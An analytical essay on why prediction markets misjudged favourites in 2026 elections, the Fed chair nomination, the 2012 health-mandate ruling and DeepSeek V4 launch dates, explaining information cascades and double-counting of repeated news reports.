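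Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that the markets were "emanations of the polls". His main evidence was that Hong's and Crowley's prices swung on election night, as if traders had no other information once the polls had failed. That is weak evidence, because prices should swing when half a point separates two candidates and Milwaukee's absentee ballots arrive late. The match between the price and the polls before the count is better evidence for his claim.

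Traders sometimes depart from the polls, and they have been both right and wrong when they did. In the Texas Democratic Senate primary in March 2026, a polling average had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole campaign. Traders kept her below 40% for much of that time, and Talarico won by more than six points, according to *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*. Before Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October, the pollster Datafolha had the race tied at 50%, while bettors gave Flávio Bolsonaro an 83% chance the day before the vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%* (2026). Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won.

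The best-known upsets of 2016 also involved shared evidence. Before the Brexit referendum that June, many observers distrusted the polls and took their probabilities from betting prices instead. Gelman (2016) argued in *Of polls and prediction markets*, a summary of an article he wrote with David Rothschild, that this can hold prices artificially steady because people are updating from the price itself. This is a form of information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and so add no new information. Before the US election that November, statistical models gave Hillary Clinton between a 72% and a 99% chance of winning, based on largely the same polls. Much of the difference came from how far each model allowed polls in different states to be wrong together.

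### The other election misses of 2026

In most of the year's upsets, markets initially gave the favorite a lower price than the 95% in Wisconsin. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives the prices for Thomas Massie and Spencer Pratt, and *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil’s Runoff* (Petrov, 2026) gives the early prices for Brazil.

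| Contest | Favourite | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky 4th District, Republican primary, May | Thomas Massie | About 75% (Kalshi) | Lost to Ed Gallrein |
| Los Angeles mayoral primary, June | Spencer Pratt, to reach the general election | About 75% (Kalshi, Polymarket) | Came third |
| Michigan Democratic Senate primary, August | Abdul El-Sayed | High 90s | Won narrowly |
| Wisconsin Democratic primary for governor, 11 August | Francesca Hong | 95% (Kalshi), 96% (Polymarket) | Lost by 0.5 points |
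| Brazilian presidential runoff, 25 October | Flávio Bolsonaro | 82% (Kalshi), about 85% (Polymarket) on 5 October | Lost to Lula |
| South Carolina Senate election, 3 November | Darline Graham | 70% (Kalshi, Polymarket) that afternoon | Lost to Annie Andrews |

By these prices, only Hong's defeat was a collapse, and the other four losers were strong favourites. A lack of interest probably doesn't explain why traders were wrong about Massie, since his contest was among the four congressional races with the most money bet on them, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). Evans also cites Pamela Evette, who lost the Republican primary for governor of South Carolina in a runoff after traders expected her to win easily. He gives no price, so her case can't be classified.

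News reports tend to blur these differences. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the favourites in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin all stood "as high as 90%". But Bolsonaro was at 77% two days before the runoff and 83% the day before. The Irish Times' *Lula’s shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) is more convincing, because an 80% favourite should lose one time in five.

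El-Sayed was priced in the high 90s in Michigan and won, so a tally of right and wrong calls would count the market as correct. But polls and prices had pointed to a comfortable victory, and he barely beat Haley Stevens, a more centrist candidate. Wisconsin voted a week later, and there too a progressive, Hong, led a centrist by a wide margin in the polls. The size of the Michigan error gave traders a reason to lower Hong's price, even though the favorite had won.

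The November midterms were a larger test, with more than $1.48 billion wagered on the day's elections. Traders correctly expected the Democrats to take both chambers of Congress, and *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) found that markets largely outperformed late polls in picking the winners of several key races. A person familiar with Polymarket put its accuracy at about 98%, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). That figure means little without a definition of accuracy, because most congressional seats are safe and easy to call.

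A single underestimate of the Democratic vote could explain the misses in both South Carolina and Texas, so they are closer to one mistake than two. Graham lost South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points (Reuters, *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds*, 2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was still ahead on both exchanges on election day (Ramirez, *Prediction markets show a tightened race for Texas governor*, 2026), but he lost to Gina Hinojosa.

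### "5% is not 0%"

Kalshi's founders defended the Wisconsin price within days. Tarek Mansour, the chief executive, pointed out that 95% had left the underdog a one-in-20 chance, and Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%". One loss can't refute a 95% price, but that doesn't mean the evidence justified 95%. The companies are less cautious about their numbers while the favourite is ahead. Polymarket had advertised Hong's 96% chance on social media and deleted the post after she lost.

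The forecaster Nate Silver wrote after the primary that people should stop treating prediction markets "as magic". He doesn't think they are a good substitute for polls or belong in forecasting models. Wisconsin gives a good reason to leave them out of models. If traders set a price mainly by reading polls, a model that combines the price with the polls counts the polls twice and comes out too confident.

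The midterms only partly support him. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near Election Day, when the polls were out of date. Traders in Wisconsin could have added information the polls lacked at that stage. Interviewing for the two August polls Hari cites had ended by 6 August, and five days later the markets still had Hong at 95%.

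## What happens when one person or a small group decides the outcome?

Traders in Wisconsin had polls of some of the voters who would decide the result. When one person or a closed meeting decides, traders have no such polls and depend on hints, leaks and guesses about character, and the decision can change after the price has peaked. The best-recorded case is the president's choice of a new chair for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in January 2026. Eight weeks before the announcement, the favourite stood at 81% on Kalshi and 90% on a smaller exchange, but he did not get the job.

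### One mind is harder to price than a million votes

Suppose each of a million voters independently has a 51% chance of backing a candidate. Her share of the vote will almost certainly land within 0.2 points of 51%, so she is practically certain to win. If one person decides the outcome and has a 51% chance of choosing her, she has only a 51% chance of winning. Real voters are not independent, as Wisconsin showed, but many of their individual whims still cancel out. A single person's whims don't, so a market price of 95% is justified only by 95% confidence about that person's choice.

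Markets also have less information to combine when one person or a small group decides. Election bets combine what thousands of people know about turnout or local opinion, but the useful knowledge about a nomination belongs to the president and a few aides. The law professor Orin Kerr raised this problem in July 2005, hours before George W. Bush named a Supreme Court nominee, in an exchange collected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *According to Tradesports betting, Bush will choose Edith Clement*. If neither Bush nor his advisers were betting, Kerr reasoned, the bettors must be outsiders reading the same newspapers and blogs as everyone else, and the price would repeat the common wisdom. Even Miriam Cherry and Robert Rogers, who in 2006 proposed using markets to predict Supreme Court rulings, wrote that markets "are not mind-reading devices" and accepted that they may do badly when one person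 decides.

A single decision-maker can also change their mind, and can see the market price. A company's managers can postpone a launch that traders consider certain, and a governor can veto a bill that most people expected to become law.

### Five changes of favourite in eight weeks

Donald Trump had to choose a successor to Jerome Powell, whose term as Fed chair ended in May 2026. The main contenders were Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor; and later Rick Rieder, an executive at the investment firm BlackRock. The December prices up to the 15th come from *Kevin vs. Kevin* (Ma, 2025), those from Christmas to 16 January come from Santiago (2026) on Kalshi's news site, and those for 24 January come from Benzinga's *Rick Rieder Emerges As Front-Runner In Fed Chair Race*. The last three rows come from *Trump Taps Kevin Warsh for Fed Chair as Markets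 React* (Cross, 2026).

| Date | Hassett | Warsh | Rieder | Recent news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | 81% | 11% | – | Trump says his list is down to one name |
| 14 December | 51% | 39% | – | Trump praises "the two Kevins" |
| 15 December | 41% | 47% | – | CNBC reports resistance to Hassett |
| 25 December | – | 24% | – | – |
| 2 January | 41.5% | – | – | – |
| 16 January | 16% | 58% | – | Trump says he wants to keep Hassett where he is |
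| 24 January | Under 10% (Polymarket) | 31% (Polymarket) | 52% | – |
| 29 January, before the reports | – | 31% | – | – |
| 29 January, evening | – | 81% | – | Reports of Warsh's White House meeting |
| 30 January, morning | – | 98.5% | – | Trump announces Warsh |

All prices are from Kalshi unless the table says otherwise. The favorite for Federal Reserve chairman was Hassett, then Warsh, then Hassett again, then Warsh, then Rieder, and finally Warsh. Rieder's lead was brief and owed much to press coverage. investingLive's *What are the betting odds for various Federal Reserve chairman candidates* (2026) put him at 48% on 26 January after an almost overnight rise, which its writer thought overdone.

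Hassett's often-quoted peak of 77% was his high on Kalshi in the week before Warsh overtook him, according to CNBC's *Kevin Warsh moves ahead in Fed chief race on Kalshi* (2025). He had stood higher on 3 December, when he also reached 90% on ForecastEx, an exchange affiliated with the broker Interactive Brokers. Torres (2025), in *Hassett's Lead Narrows as President Trump Begins Interviews with Warsh*, records his slide to 80% on 9 December and 72% on the 10th. By 15 December he was at 43%, according to Torres's *Next Fed Chair* (2025).

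So Hassett's defeat was a collapse on ForecastEx and the failure of a strong favourite on Kalshi. The ForecastEx price had very little money behind it. On 10 December traders there held about 26,000 open contracts on the nomination, with a total payout of about $26,000. Kalshi did have a collapse, but it was in the odds against Warsh. When his price there touched 10%, traders were giving a 90% chance that Trump would not pick him.

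Trading in the Fed chair nomination market reached $806.9 million, with $597.4 million on Polymarket and $209.5 million on Kalshi, according to DeFi Rate's *Kevin Warsh Fed Chair Nomination Official, Settling $807M Prediction Market* (2026). That total counts every contract at its $1 face value, even one bought for 5 cents, so traders spent less than the total suggests. Most of the trading also came after Hassett's peak. Fox Business' *Prediction markets favor Hassett, Warsh as Trump’s top picks for Fed chair* put Kalshi's volume at only $10.2 million in mid-December, about 5% of its final figure. Asianet Newsable put it at $35.5 million on 16 January, the day Trump all but ruled Hassett out, so more than four fifths of Kalshi's volume came later. The $807 million is therefore no evidence that a large, well-funded crowd believed in Hassett.

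### Had Trump already decided on Hassett?

The reporting suggests that traders read Trump's preference correctly in early December and that he then changed his mind. He told a cabinet meeting he had narrowed the list to one and later that day called Hassett a "potential Fed chair". The White House cancelled the remaining interviews. Schwartz and Timiraos (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The fight over the next Fed chair is spilling out across DC* that Trump had privately told aides he wasn't sold on Warsh. A senior official told the Journal that Warsh was "finished", and by late 2025 Hassett believed he had the job, according to the Journal's later reconstruction, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's Fed pick mocked as ‘used car salesman’ by president's own administration*. An official trading on inside knowledge that week would probably have bet on Hassett and lost.

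On 10 December Warsh had an interview that Trump considered strong. In January the Justice Department subpoenaed the Fed as part of a criminal investigation of Powell. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told clients that the subpoenas had angered Republican senators and made a close Trump ally harder to confirm, according to Rugaber (2026), *Bond yields jump after Trump hints Hassett won't be named Fed chair*. Traders on 3 December could not have known about either event.

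Traders could still have allowed for the chance that something would come up. Let *q* be the probability that the decider prefers the favourite today, and *s* the probability that this preference lasts until the announcement. If we ignore the small chance that the decider switches to the favourite later, the fair price is *q* × *s*. Suppose Trump had a 3% chance of changing his mind each week, and traders were certain that he currently wanted Hassett, so *q* was 1. Over the eight weeks to the announcement, *s* would be 0.97⁸, or about 78%, which is close to Kalshi's price. To justify a price of 90%, the weekly chance would have to be about 1.3%, even with *q* at 1.

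The 90% was therefore too high for a president whose choices, Schwartz and Timiraos noted, often shift while he considers important appointments. He had also said in November that he knew whom he would pick, and in December he named two favourites four days after saying he had "a pretty good idea", as Dlouhy (2025) reported in *Trump names Warsh, Hassett as top Fed contenders, WSJ says*. The traders' best defence is that they expected a quicker announcement. *Who Will Trump Pick As Next Fed Chair?*, from Stocktwits, reported that Polymarket prices in late November implied a slightly better than even chance of one before the new year. Over four weeks, the 3% rate gives a fair price of 89%, but any doubt about the preference itself would lower that price. There were reasons for doubt, since the cancelled interviews included Hassett's own and the White House called any prediction "pure speculation",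 as investingLive (2025) reported.

Something similar applies to the price on the evening of 29 January, which turned out to be right. At 8:36 p.m. Political Wire's *Trump Leaning Towards Kevin Warsh for Fed Chair* (2026) relayed a report by the journalist Rachel Bade that Trump had signalled to allies that he would probably choose Warsh. Rieder was still a finalist and nobody had received an offer. By the early hours of 30 January, Warsh was at 93% on Polymarket and 94% on Kalshi, according to The Block's *Kevin Warsh odds jump to 93% on Polymarket* (2026). Bade's report was in some ways weaker evidence than traders had on 3 December, when Trump himself had said that only one name was left. But Trump was due to announce his choice that morning, and if the risk of a change of mind is 3% a week, it is about 0.2% over half a day.

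Being the favourite also changes how other people behave. Bond investors told the Treasury in November that they feared Hassett would cut interest rates to please Trump. Wall Street figures called officials on Warsh's behalf, hoping to push Hassett out, and argued mainly that bond markets would not see Hassett as independent. Hassett then told a television interviewer that Trump's opinion would carry no weight in the Fed's votes. The remark may have reassured investors, but Torres thought it had cost Hassett support among traders. None of these accounts describes Trump reacting to the odds, so the evidence for this effect is limited to lobbyists, who had a reason to act once Hassett looked likely to win.

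If a high price provokes opposition, the fair price has to allow for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a contender would have a 95% chance if nobody noticed him, but loses 0.3 percentage points for every point his price is above 50%. The fair price *p* then satisfies *p* = 95 − 0.3(*p* − 50), which gives about 85%. A price of 95% would be too high, because the opposition it provoked would lower his chance to 81.5%.

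### The health insurance ruling of 2012

Prediction markets also famously missed the Supreme Court's ruling on the individual mandate, the part of Barack Obama's health care law that required most Americans to buy insurance. In January 2011 Intrade, an Irish real-money exchange, opened a contract on whether the Court would find the mandate unconstitutional. The price started at 37% and stayed near there, with little trading, until the Court heard oral arguments in late March 2012. It then rose above 60% as trading picked up. On 28 June the Court upheld the mandate by five votes to four.

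Accounts of the final price differ, but all make the outcome a strong favourite. HuffPost reported on the day of the ruling that the price had been nearly 80% earlier in June and about 70% just before the ruling. David Leonhardt of the New York Times put it at about 75% until that morning. *Forecasting the Decisions of the US Supreme Court* (Vaughan Williams, 2015) has it approaching 80% the day before, and *Why Intrade failed* (Gandel, 2013) gives an 80% chance "up until the moment" of the announcement.

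Leonhardt made two criticisms. The first was that Intrade's markets drew few traders and could adjust too slowly. According to the extract in Afflictor's *The Market — The Wisdom Of Crowds — Turned Out To Be Wrong*, he checked the odds several times a day as rumours about the ruling spread, and they barely moved. The second was that a crowd has little to contribute when very few people hold the information, as with the choice of a pope or a vice-presidential candidate, or arguably a court ruling. He quoted the economist Justin Wolfers calling one class of these markets "basically pointless". Leonhardt proposed combining markets with carefully chosen experts, partly through the people one follows on Twitter.

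Robin Hanson, an economist and an early advocate of prediction markets, replied in *Leonhardt Blows It*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. A price of 75%, he wrote, openly implies that the forecast will be wrong a quarter of the time. He agreed that a court market was unlikely to extract inside information, but argued that a Twitter feed has no better access to the justices and that traders read Twitter too. People who disagree with the price can bet against it, and those who know less tend to lose money and leave.

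Hanson is right about Twitter and about what one failure at 75% proves. His appeal to markets' generally good calibration is weaker, because calibration studies mostly sort contracts by subject, which puts a Senate race in the same group as a president's private choice. Traders could be well calibrated on politics as a whole but overconfident about nominations.

A better test is whether traders misread the evidence they had, which Vaughan Williams examined in detail. On the second and most important day of the arguments, Chief Justice John Roberts directed 83% of his words at the government's lawyer, and Anthony Kennedy, the other likely swing vote, directed 67%. Justices tend to speak more to the side they will vote against, so the word counts pointed to a 5–4 defeat for the mandate, and the price rose accordingly. The day before the ruling, Nate Silver warned that traders were giving the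 arguments too much weight.

But the traders were correct about the question everyone considered central. The Court held that Congress could not impose the mandate under its power to regulate commerce. Roberts then saved the mandate by treating the penalty for going without insurance as a tax. He had hinted at this during the arguments, when he let the government's lawyer explain why Congress had avoided the word "tax" and restated the answer without challenging it. Vaughan Williams suggests that, in retrospect, the forecasting question should have had two parts, one for the commerce power and one for the taxing power.

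Some experts did better than Intrade. In an American Bar Association survey of academics, journalists and lawyers, apparently taken before the arguments, 85% expected the Court to uphold the law, and more expected Roberts than Kennedy to vote for it. Political scientists Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman used a model that allowed for respect for precedent and put the chance of the Court overturning the law at 30%. But Vaughan Williams found that experts had tended to give precedent too much weight, so some predicted the right outcome for reasons the Court rejected.

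The price may also have been right for part of the spring. An article in Salon, quoted in Straight Dope Message Board's *Election predictions*, argued that the dissent reads like a majority opinion that lost its fifth vote at the last moment. The dissent refers 15 times to Ruth Bader Ginsburg's concurring opinion as a "dissent", which would make sense if the justices who wrote it had expected to win. If Roberts did switch, traders had correctly judged his initial leaning but, like those who backed Hassett, had not allowed enough for a reversal. The wording suggests that he switched, but it can't show when.

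A statistical model built on past cases correctly predicted 75% of the Court's decisions in the term that began in October 2002, while legal experts got 59% right. The best players in a later online forecasting league also got 75% right. Some cases are easier to predict than others, but for a closely divided case like this one, 75% was already the highest price that these records could justify.

### Clement, Shapiro and the conclave

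Three other cases often appear in lists of market failures. None of the favourites in them reached 90%.

| Decision | Favourite | Highest price | Late price | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court nomination, 19 July 2005 | Edith Clement | 88% (Tradesports) | 19–29%, about two hours before the news | Strong favourite |
| Democratic vice-presidential pick, August 2024 | Josh Shapiro | 80% (BetUS), 72% (PredictIt), 69% (Polymarket) | 54%, average of four markets | Strong favourite |
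| Papal conclave, May 2025 | Pietro Parolin | 28% (Polymarket), before the white smoke | Rose on the white smoke | Neither |

The 88% for Clement was the price of the last trade. The best offer to buy was then 60 and the best offer to sell was 85.5, so a trader who wanted to bet against her could get only 60. By 5:30 p.m. traders had moved to another judge, Edith Jones, at 50–54%. John Roberts, whom Bush nominated, rose from 1% at 5:55 to 30% by 6:48, about an hour before the Associated Press reported his name. He briefly led at 41.9% at 7:00, then fell back among the favourites, and his price jumped from 60 to 90 within one minute, at 7:46, according to trading data in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trading in Roberts Futures at Tradesports* (2005).

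Jim Lindgren, Kerr's co-blogger, thought this a respectable performance. According to *The Magic of Markets* (Farrell, 2005), his test was whether traders did better than experts who also lacked first-hand knowledge. Kerr thought it was easier to scan the headlines. I think Kerr was right, at least about that afternoon. The announcement was due that evening, so Bush had almost certainly chosen by the time Clement reached 88%, and a later change of mind can't excuse the traders' error. The early rise in Roberts's price is some evidence that news was leaking into the market, but it was of little use to anyone who needed a forecast before that evening.

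Kamala Harris's choice of running mate in 2024 looks similar, although it is less clear when she decided. Mark Kelly had been the favourite a week before Josh Shapiro took the lead, according to Fox Business' *Kamala Harris VP pick*. On the morning of 5 August, Shapiro was at 68% on Polymarket and Tim Walz at 23%, according to CoinDesk's *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024). Overnight the betting averages narrowed to 54.1% and 41.5%, possibly because of a social media video, according to MNI's *MN Gov. Walz Spikes In Dem VP Betting Market Odds* (2024). Harris chose Walz that day.

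Traders were not confident about the conclave. Parolin had the highest price at 28%, as CoinDesk (2025) reported, so even if the second favourite had equalled him, at least 44% was left for other cardinals. Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV, was at 1% to 2%. Counting individual contracts would misleadingly record a collapse, because "not Prevost" had stood at 98% or more. If a hundred cardinals each trade at 1%, one of the hundred "no" contracts at 99% has to fail. Silver argued in Silver Bulletin's *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* that the low price was probably a good summary of conventional wisdom. Traders made a more revealing error when white smoke signalled a quick decision and they bid Parolin up, assuming that speed favoured the front-runner. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN (2025) that he would expect conclave markets to be among the worst calibrated, since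 they produce a result only every decade or two and the cardinals deliberate in secret.

Multiplying the chances of failure for Hassett (19% on Kalshi), Clement (12%), the mandate (25%) and Shapiro (31% on Polymarket) gives less than 1 in 500. That would be strong evidence against the markets if someone had picked the four in advance, but they are well known because the favourites lost. Gandel mentions that Intrade correctly predicted the previous papal election, which few people remember. Barry Ritholtz, an investor and blogger, had been collecting Intrade's misses for years. In *Individual Mandate to be ruled unconstitutional by the US Supreme Court* (2012), he blamed them on the social distance between traders and the people who decide. His list has the same selection problem, and it also includes mass elections such as the 2006 fight for the Senate. Traders also don't need to resemble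 the people who decide if they can get good information about them.

### Secrets, schedules and announced decisions

Sometimes a few people do have good information and bet on it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at bets placed at 35 cents or less. Of these long-shot bets, 14% won overall, but 52% won in military and defence markets. In the last twelve hours before those markets closed, more of them won than lost. Bets at 35 cents or less should win at most 35% of the time, so the 52% figure is hard to explain unless some buyers knew what was planned. Employees who know a product's launch date could also bet on it.

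Such bets make the price more accurate, but often only at the last minute. Until then, everyone else sees a confident "no" that no insider has yet bet against. The Hassett case differs because the people close to the decision were also mistaken, so insider trading would not have corrected the price.

Small groups can be predictable. Twelve people vote on US interest rates, yet traders favoured the correct outcome in every scheduled central-bank decision that Fan and colleagues studied. The Fed meets on fixed dates, publishes its reasoning and usually avoids surprising investors. A president who enjoys suspense has no such habits, and a court gives no official signal between the arguments and the ruling.

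Even an announced decision can leave some doubt. Trump named Warsh on 30 January, but the White House did not send the nomination to the Senate until weeks later, and the contracts stayed open in the meantime. Warsh's odds were above 95% for most of February. Then the economist Judy Shelton's odds rose to as much as 5%, and Warsh's were about 93% just before the formal submission. DeFi Rate attributes the discount partly to Trump's reputation for changing course on nominations. After the experience with Hassett, 93 cents was a reasonable price, although the contracts paid buyers the full dollar.

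## How does a rumour become a near-certain price?

Probably few of the traders who bought Hassett at 81 cents had a source in the White House. They read the same news reports, watched what other traders did and looked at the price. Each of these habits is sensible, but together they can turn one person's tip into a price of 90% or more. Economists worked out the basic mechanism in 1992.

### How two tips can settle a hundred decisions

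Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) opens with an example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion gives A a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The person whose tip favours A happens to arrive first and goes to A. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A whichever tip she had, so the third person learns nothing about her tip from her choice and is in the same position she was. All hundred eat at A, although their combined tips strongly favour B.

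Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch gave the pattern its name in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, also from 1992. A small example shows how their model works. Suppose a company is equally likely to release a new model this month or not, and each person gets a private tip that is right three times out of four. A "yes" tip is then three times as likely if the release is coming (75%) as if it isn't (25%). People bet "yes" or "no" in turn, at fixed even odds. They can see the earlier bets but not the tips behind them, and anyone who is undecided follows their own tip. (In the original, an undecided person tosses a coin, which changes the numbers slightly.)

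1. The first person has a "yes" tip. For her the odds of a release are 3 to 1, so she bets "yes", and everyone can work out what her tip was.
2. The second person also has a "yes" tip. The odds are now 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, and he bets "yes". With a "no" tip he would have faced even odds and bet "no", and the third person would have started from scratch.
3. The third person has a "no" tip, which divides the odds by 3. They are still 3 to 1 in favour, so she bets "yes" against her own information. She would have bet "yes" with a "yes" tip as well, so her bet reveals nothing.
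4. The fourth person knows only what the third person knew, plus his own tip. He bets "yes" too, and so does everyone after him.

The cascade starts once one answer leads by two visible tips. The odds that this answer is right are then 9 to 1, so one cascade in ten settles on the wrong answer. If a hundred people had pooled their tips instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a million.

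An observer who understands this should stay at 90% however many people join, because the evidence still amounts to two tips, but someone who mistakes ten "yes" bets for ten separate tips would put the odds at 59,049 to 1 (3¹⁰). The overconfidence therefore comes from misreading the cascade, and a crowd that read it correctly would be perfectly calibrated. Bikhchandani and his colleagues also stressed that cascades are fragile, because so little evidence supports them. In the example, one public report as strong as two "no" tips would bring the odds back to even, even if hundreds of people had bet "yes".

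### A moving price should break the chain

Unlike the bettors in this example, a trader pays more as other people buy. Avery and Zemsky based an objection on this in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998). In the simplest version of their model, the price always equals the probability implied by past trades. In the example, the price would be 75 cents after the first purchase and 90 after the second. The third person, who has a "no" tip, still thinks the chance is 75%. That was a reason to bet "yes" at even odds, but at 90 cents it is a reason to sell. Her sale takes the price back to 75 cents, so the price now reflects her tip. Later traders' tips affect the price in the same way, and it gradually approaches the truth.

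Herding returns if traders are unsure about more than the event itself. For example, the market may not know whether anyone has private news. Traders who do have news recognise a run of purchases as informed, but the market treats it partly as noise and raises the price too slowly. A trader with a weak "no" tip may then think "yes" is still underpriced and buy it. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding distorts the price only slightly. The distortion can be much larger if the market also doesn't know how well informed the typical trader is, because a run of purchases by poorly informed people copying each other looks the same as a run by well-informed people who agree. The price can then climb a long way before contrary evidence pulls it down.

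A widely read news report creates the same confusion, because twenty buyers who all read one article look the same in the trading record as twenty buyers who each had their own tip.

Fees add to the problem near the top of the price range. Suppose a trader gets a tip that divides the odds by 1.25. If the price is 50 cents, the tip lowers her estimate to about 44%, and she can expect to make nearly 6 cents a contract by selling, before fees. If the price is 95 cents, the same tip lowers her estimate only to 93.8%, and a 2-cent fee would turn the trade into a loss. She therefore doesn't trade, and the price stays at 95 cents without reflecting her information.

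### Three reports, or one report three times

A rumour can become a near-certain price when traders count repeated reports as independent evidence. A trader might start at even odds on a release, then see three reports that it is coming, each three times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If two of them share a source and the third is separate, the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. If two merely repeat the other, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. A trader who can't tell these cases apart may put the probability 21 points too high, expecting to be wrong about once in 28 times when the true figure is one in four.

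Reports can also share a cause without copying each other. Suppose ten employees independently tell reporters that their company plans to launch on 1 March, and all ten are right about the plan. If such plans hold 60% of the time, the chance of a launch on that date is only about 60%. A reader who treats the ten reports as independent evidence of a launch will put the chance close to 100%, but the reports are only evidence that the plan exists, not that it will hold. Traders made a similar mistake about Hassett when they read Trump's preference correctly but underestimated the chance that he would change his mind.

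If a report moves a contract from 50 to 75 cents, the price itself becomes another copy of the report. A trader who treats the two as separate evidence, each implying odds of 3 to 1, multiplies them and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. If she buys until the contract reaches 90 cents, the next reader who makes the same mistake starts from an even higher price. Forecasters who took their probabilities from betting prices before the Brexit vote were exposed to the same feedback loop.

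*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines when people treat a price as a signal worth following. During the Biden–Trump debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory jumped by 11 points, but only 2 points of the gain remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, a jump of the same size lasted the full four hours. A variance ratio is one way to tell such moves apart. It divides the variance of half-hour price changes by six times the variance of five-minute changes. The ratio is 1 if the price moves at random, below 1 if moves tend to reverse, and above 1 if they build on each other.

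The ratio can expose a burst of buying that soon fades. It is less useful against a rumour, because when everyone believes the rumour, the price doesn't reverse until the date passes. Nechepurenko's wider index, which includes the ratio, also rises when nearly all the trading is on one side, which is what a shared report produces. The index is meant to predict how strongly people will follow a price, so a high score isn't evidence that the price is right.

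### The launch dates for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose cheap models led to a fall in technology shares in January 2025. Its next major model, V4, came out on 24 April 2026, after news reports and rumours of several earlier dates.

On 9 January The Information, a technology news site, cited two people with direct knowledge of the plan in reporting that V4 would launch "in the coming weeks". According to Jordamøn's *The February Model Blitz* (2026), Reuters repeated the story with a target of mid-February, near the Lunar New Year on 17 February. Enthusiasts set up tracker pages and a fan website, but the holiday passed without a release.

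The next date came from the Financial Times, which reported on 27 February that DeepSeek would launch V4 before the "Two Sessions", the parliamentary meetings that began on 4 March. Two sources had told the newspaper that DeepSeek planned to release the model. Other outlets repeated the story within days. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* both credit the Financial Times. TechNode (2026), which reported on 2 March that the launch would come "this week", names no other source. The Independent's *DeepSeek to release long-awaited AI model to challenge ChatGPT* (2026) also cites a Reuters report, but that report covered which chipmakers had seen the model early, not the launch date.

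The claim became stronger as others repeated it. TechNode's short item reported that DeepSeek was planning a release, "according to people familiar with the matter". aiscroll's *DeepSeek V4 Ready for Launch* claimed that TechNode had cited sources inside DeepSeek who called a release that week "certain", but TechNode's item contains no such statement. To a reader who saw both, a newspaper's sources and company insiders would have seemed to agree.

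On 9 March Chinese technology media reported that DeepSeek's website had an updated model, which users named "V4 Lite". DeepSeek announced nothing, according to Futurescope (2026). Two days later an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models. Its profile listed a trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the capacity to process a million tokens, or pieces of text, at once. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* quotes an engineer saying that these figures matched the V4 specifications in circulation, which were themselves rumours. A second engineer, who ran his own tests, thought the model was probably not V4. He was right. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed* reported that the phone and car maker Xiaomi had built Hunter Alpha.

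### What traders paid for those dates

Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* (2026) shows the double counting in a comment by an automated trader. The account bought "yes" at 80% in the first days of March, citing TechNode, PYMNTS and Yahoo Finance. It argued that "the convergence of independent sources" and the political timing justified a price above 80%. TechNode and PYMNTS were both repeating the Financial Times. Yahoo Finance seems to have carried the same story, because Tech Jacks Solutions' *DeepSeek V4 Expected This Week as China's Flagship AI Model Returns* credits "Financial Times / Reuters via Yahoo Finance". All three sources therefore appear to rely on one Financial Times story, which had two informants.

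The market's description added to the circularity by citing, as context, a price of about 69% for the same event in a different market. A trader who took that price as evidence was relying on people who had probably read the same news.

The table compares the Manifold and Polymarket prices. It also includes Manifold's *March 2026 AI model releases* (2026), a market covering many models. The Polymarket prices come from PolyPulse's *DeepSeek V4 released by March 15?* (2026) and the site's pages for the 21 March and 31 March contracts.

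| Date in 2026 | Platform | Outcome | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 March | Manifold | V4 in March | 80% |
| 7 March | Manifold, many models | "V4-Lite" in March | 94% |
| 7 March | Manifold, many models | Full V4 in March | 59% |
| About 12 March | Polymarket | V4 by 15 March | 3% |
| About 12 March | Polymarket | V4 by 21 March | 17.5% |
| About 12 March | Polymarket | V4 by 31 March | 33.5% |
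| About 13 March | Manifold | V4 in March | 64%, then 53% |
| About 15 March | Manifold | V4 in March | 78% |
| 25 March | Manifold | V4 in March | 10% |

V4's release in March was a strong favourite at 80%, but it did not happen. The only near-certain "yes" in the table is the 94% for V4-Lite, two days before the website update. DeepSeek did not announce a model of that name in March, so the 94% counts as a collapse if the market required an official release.

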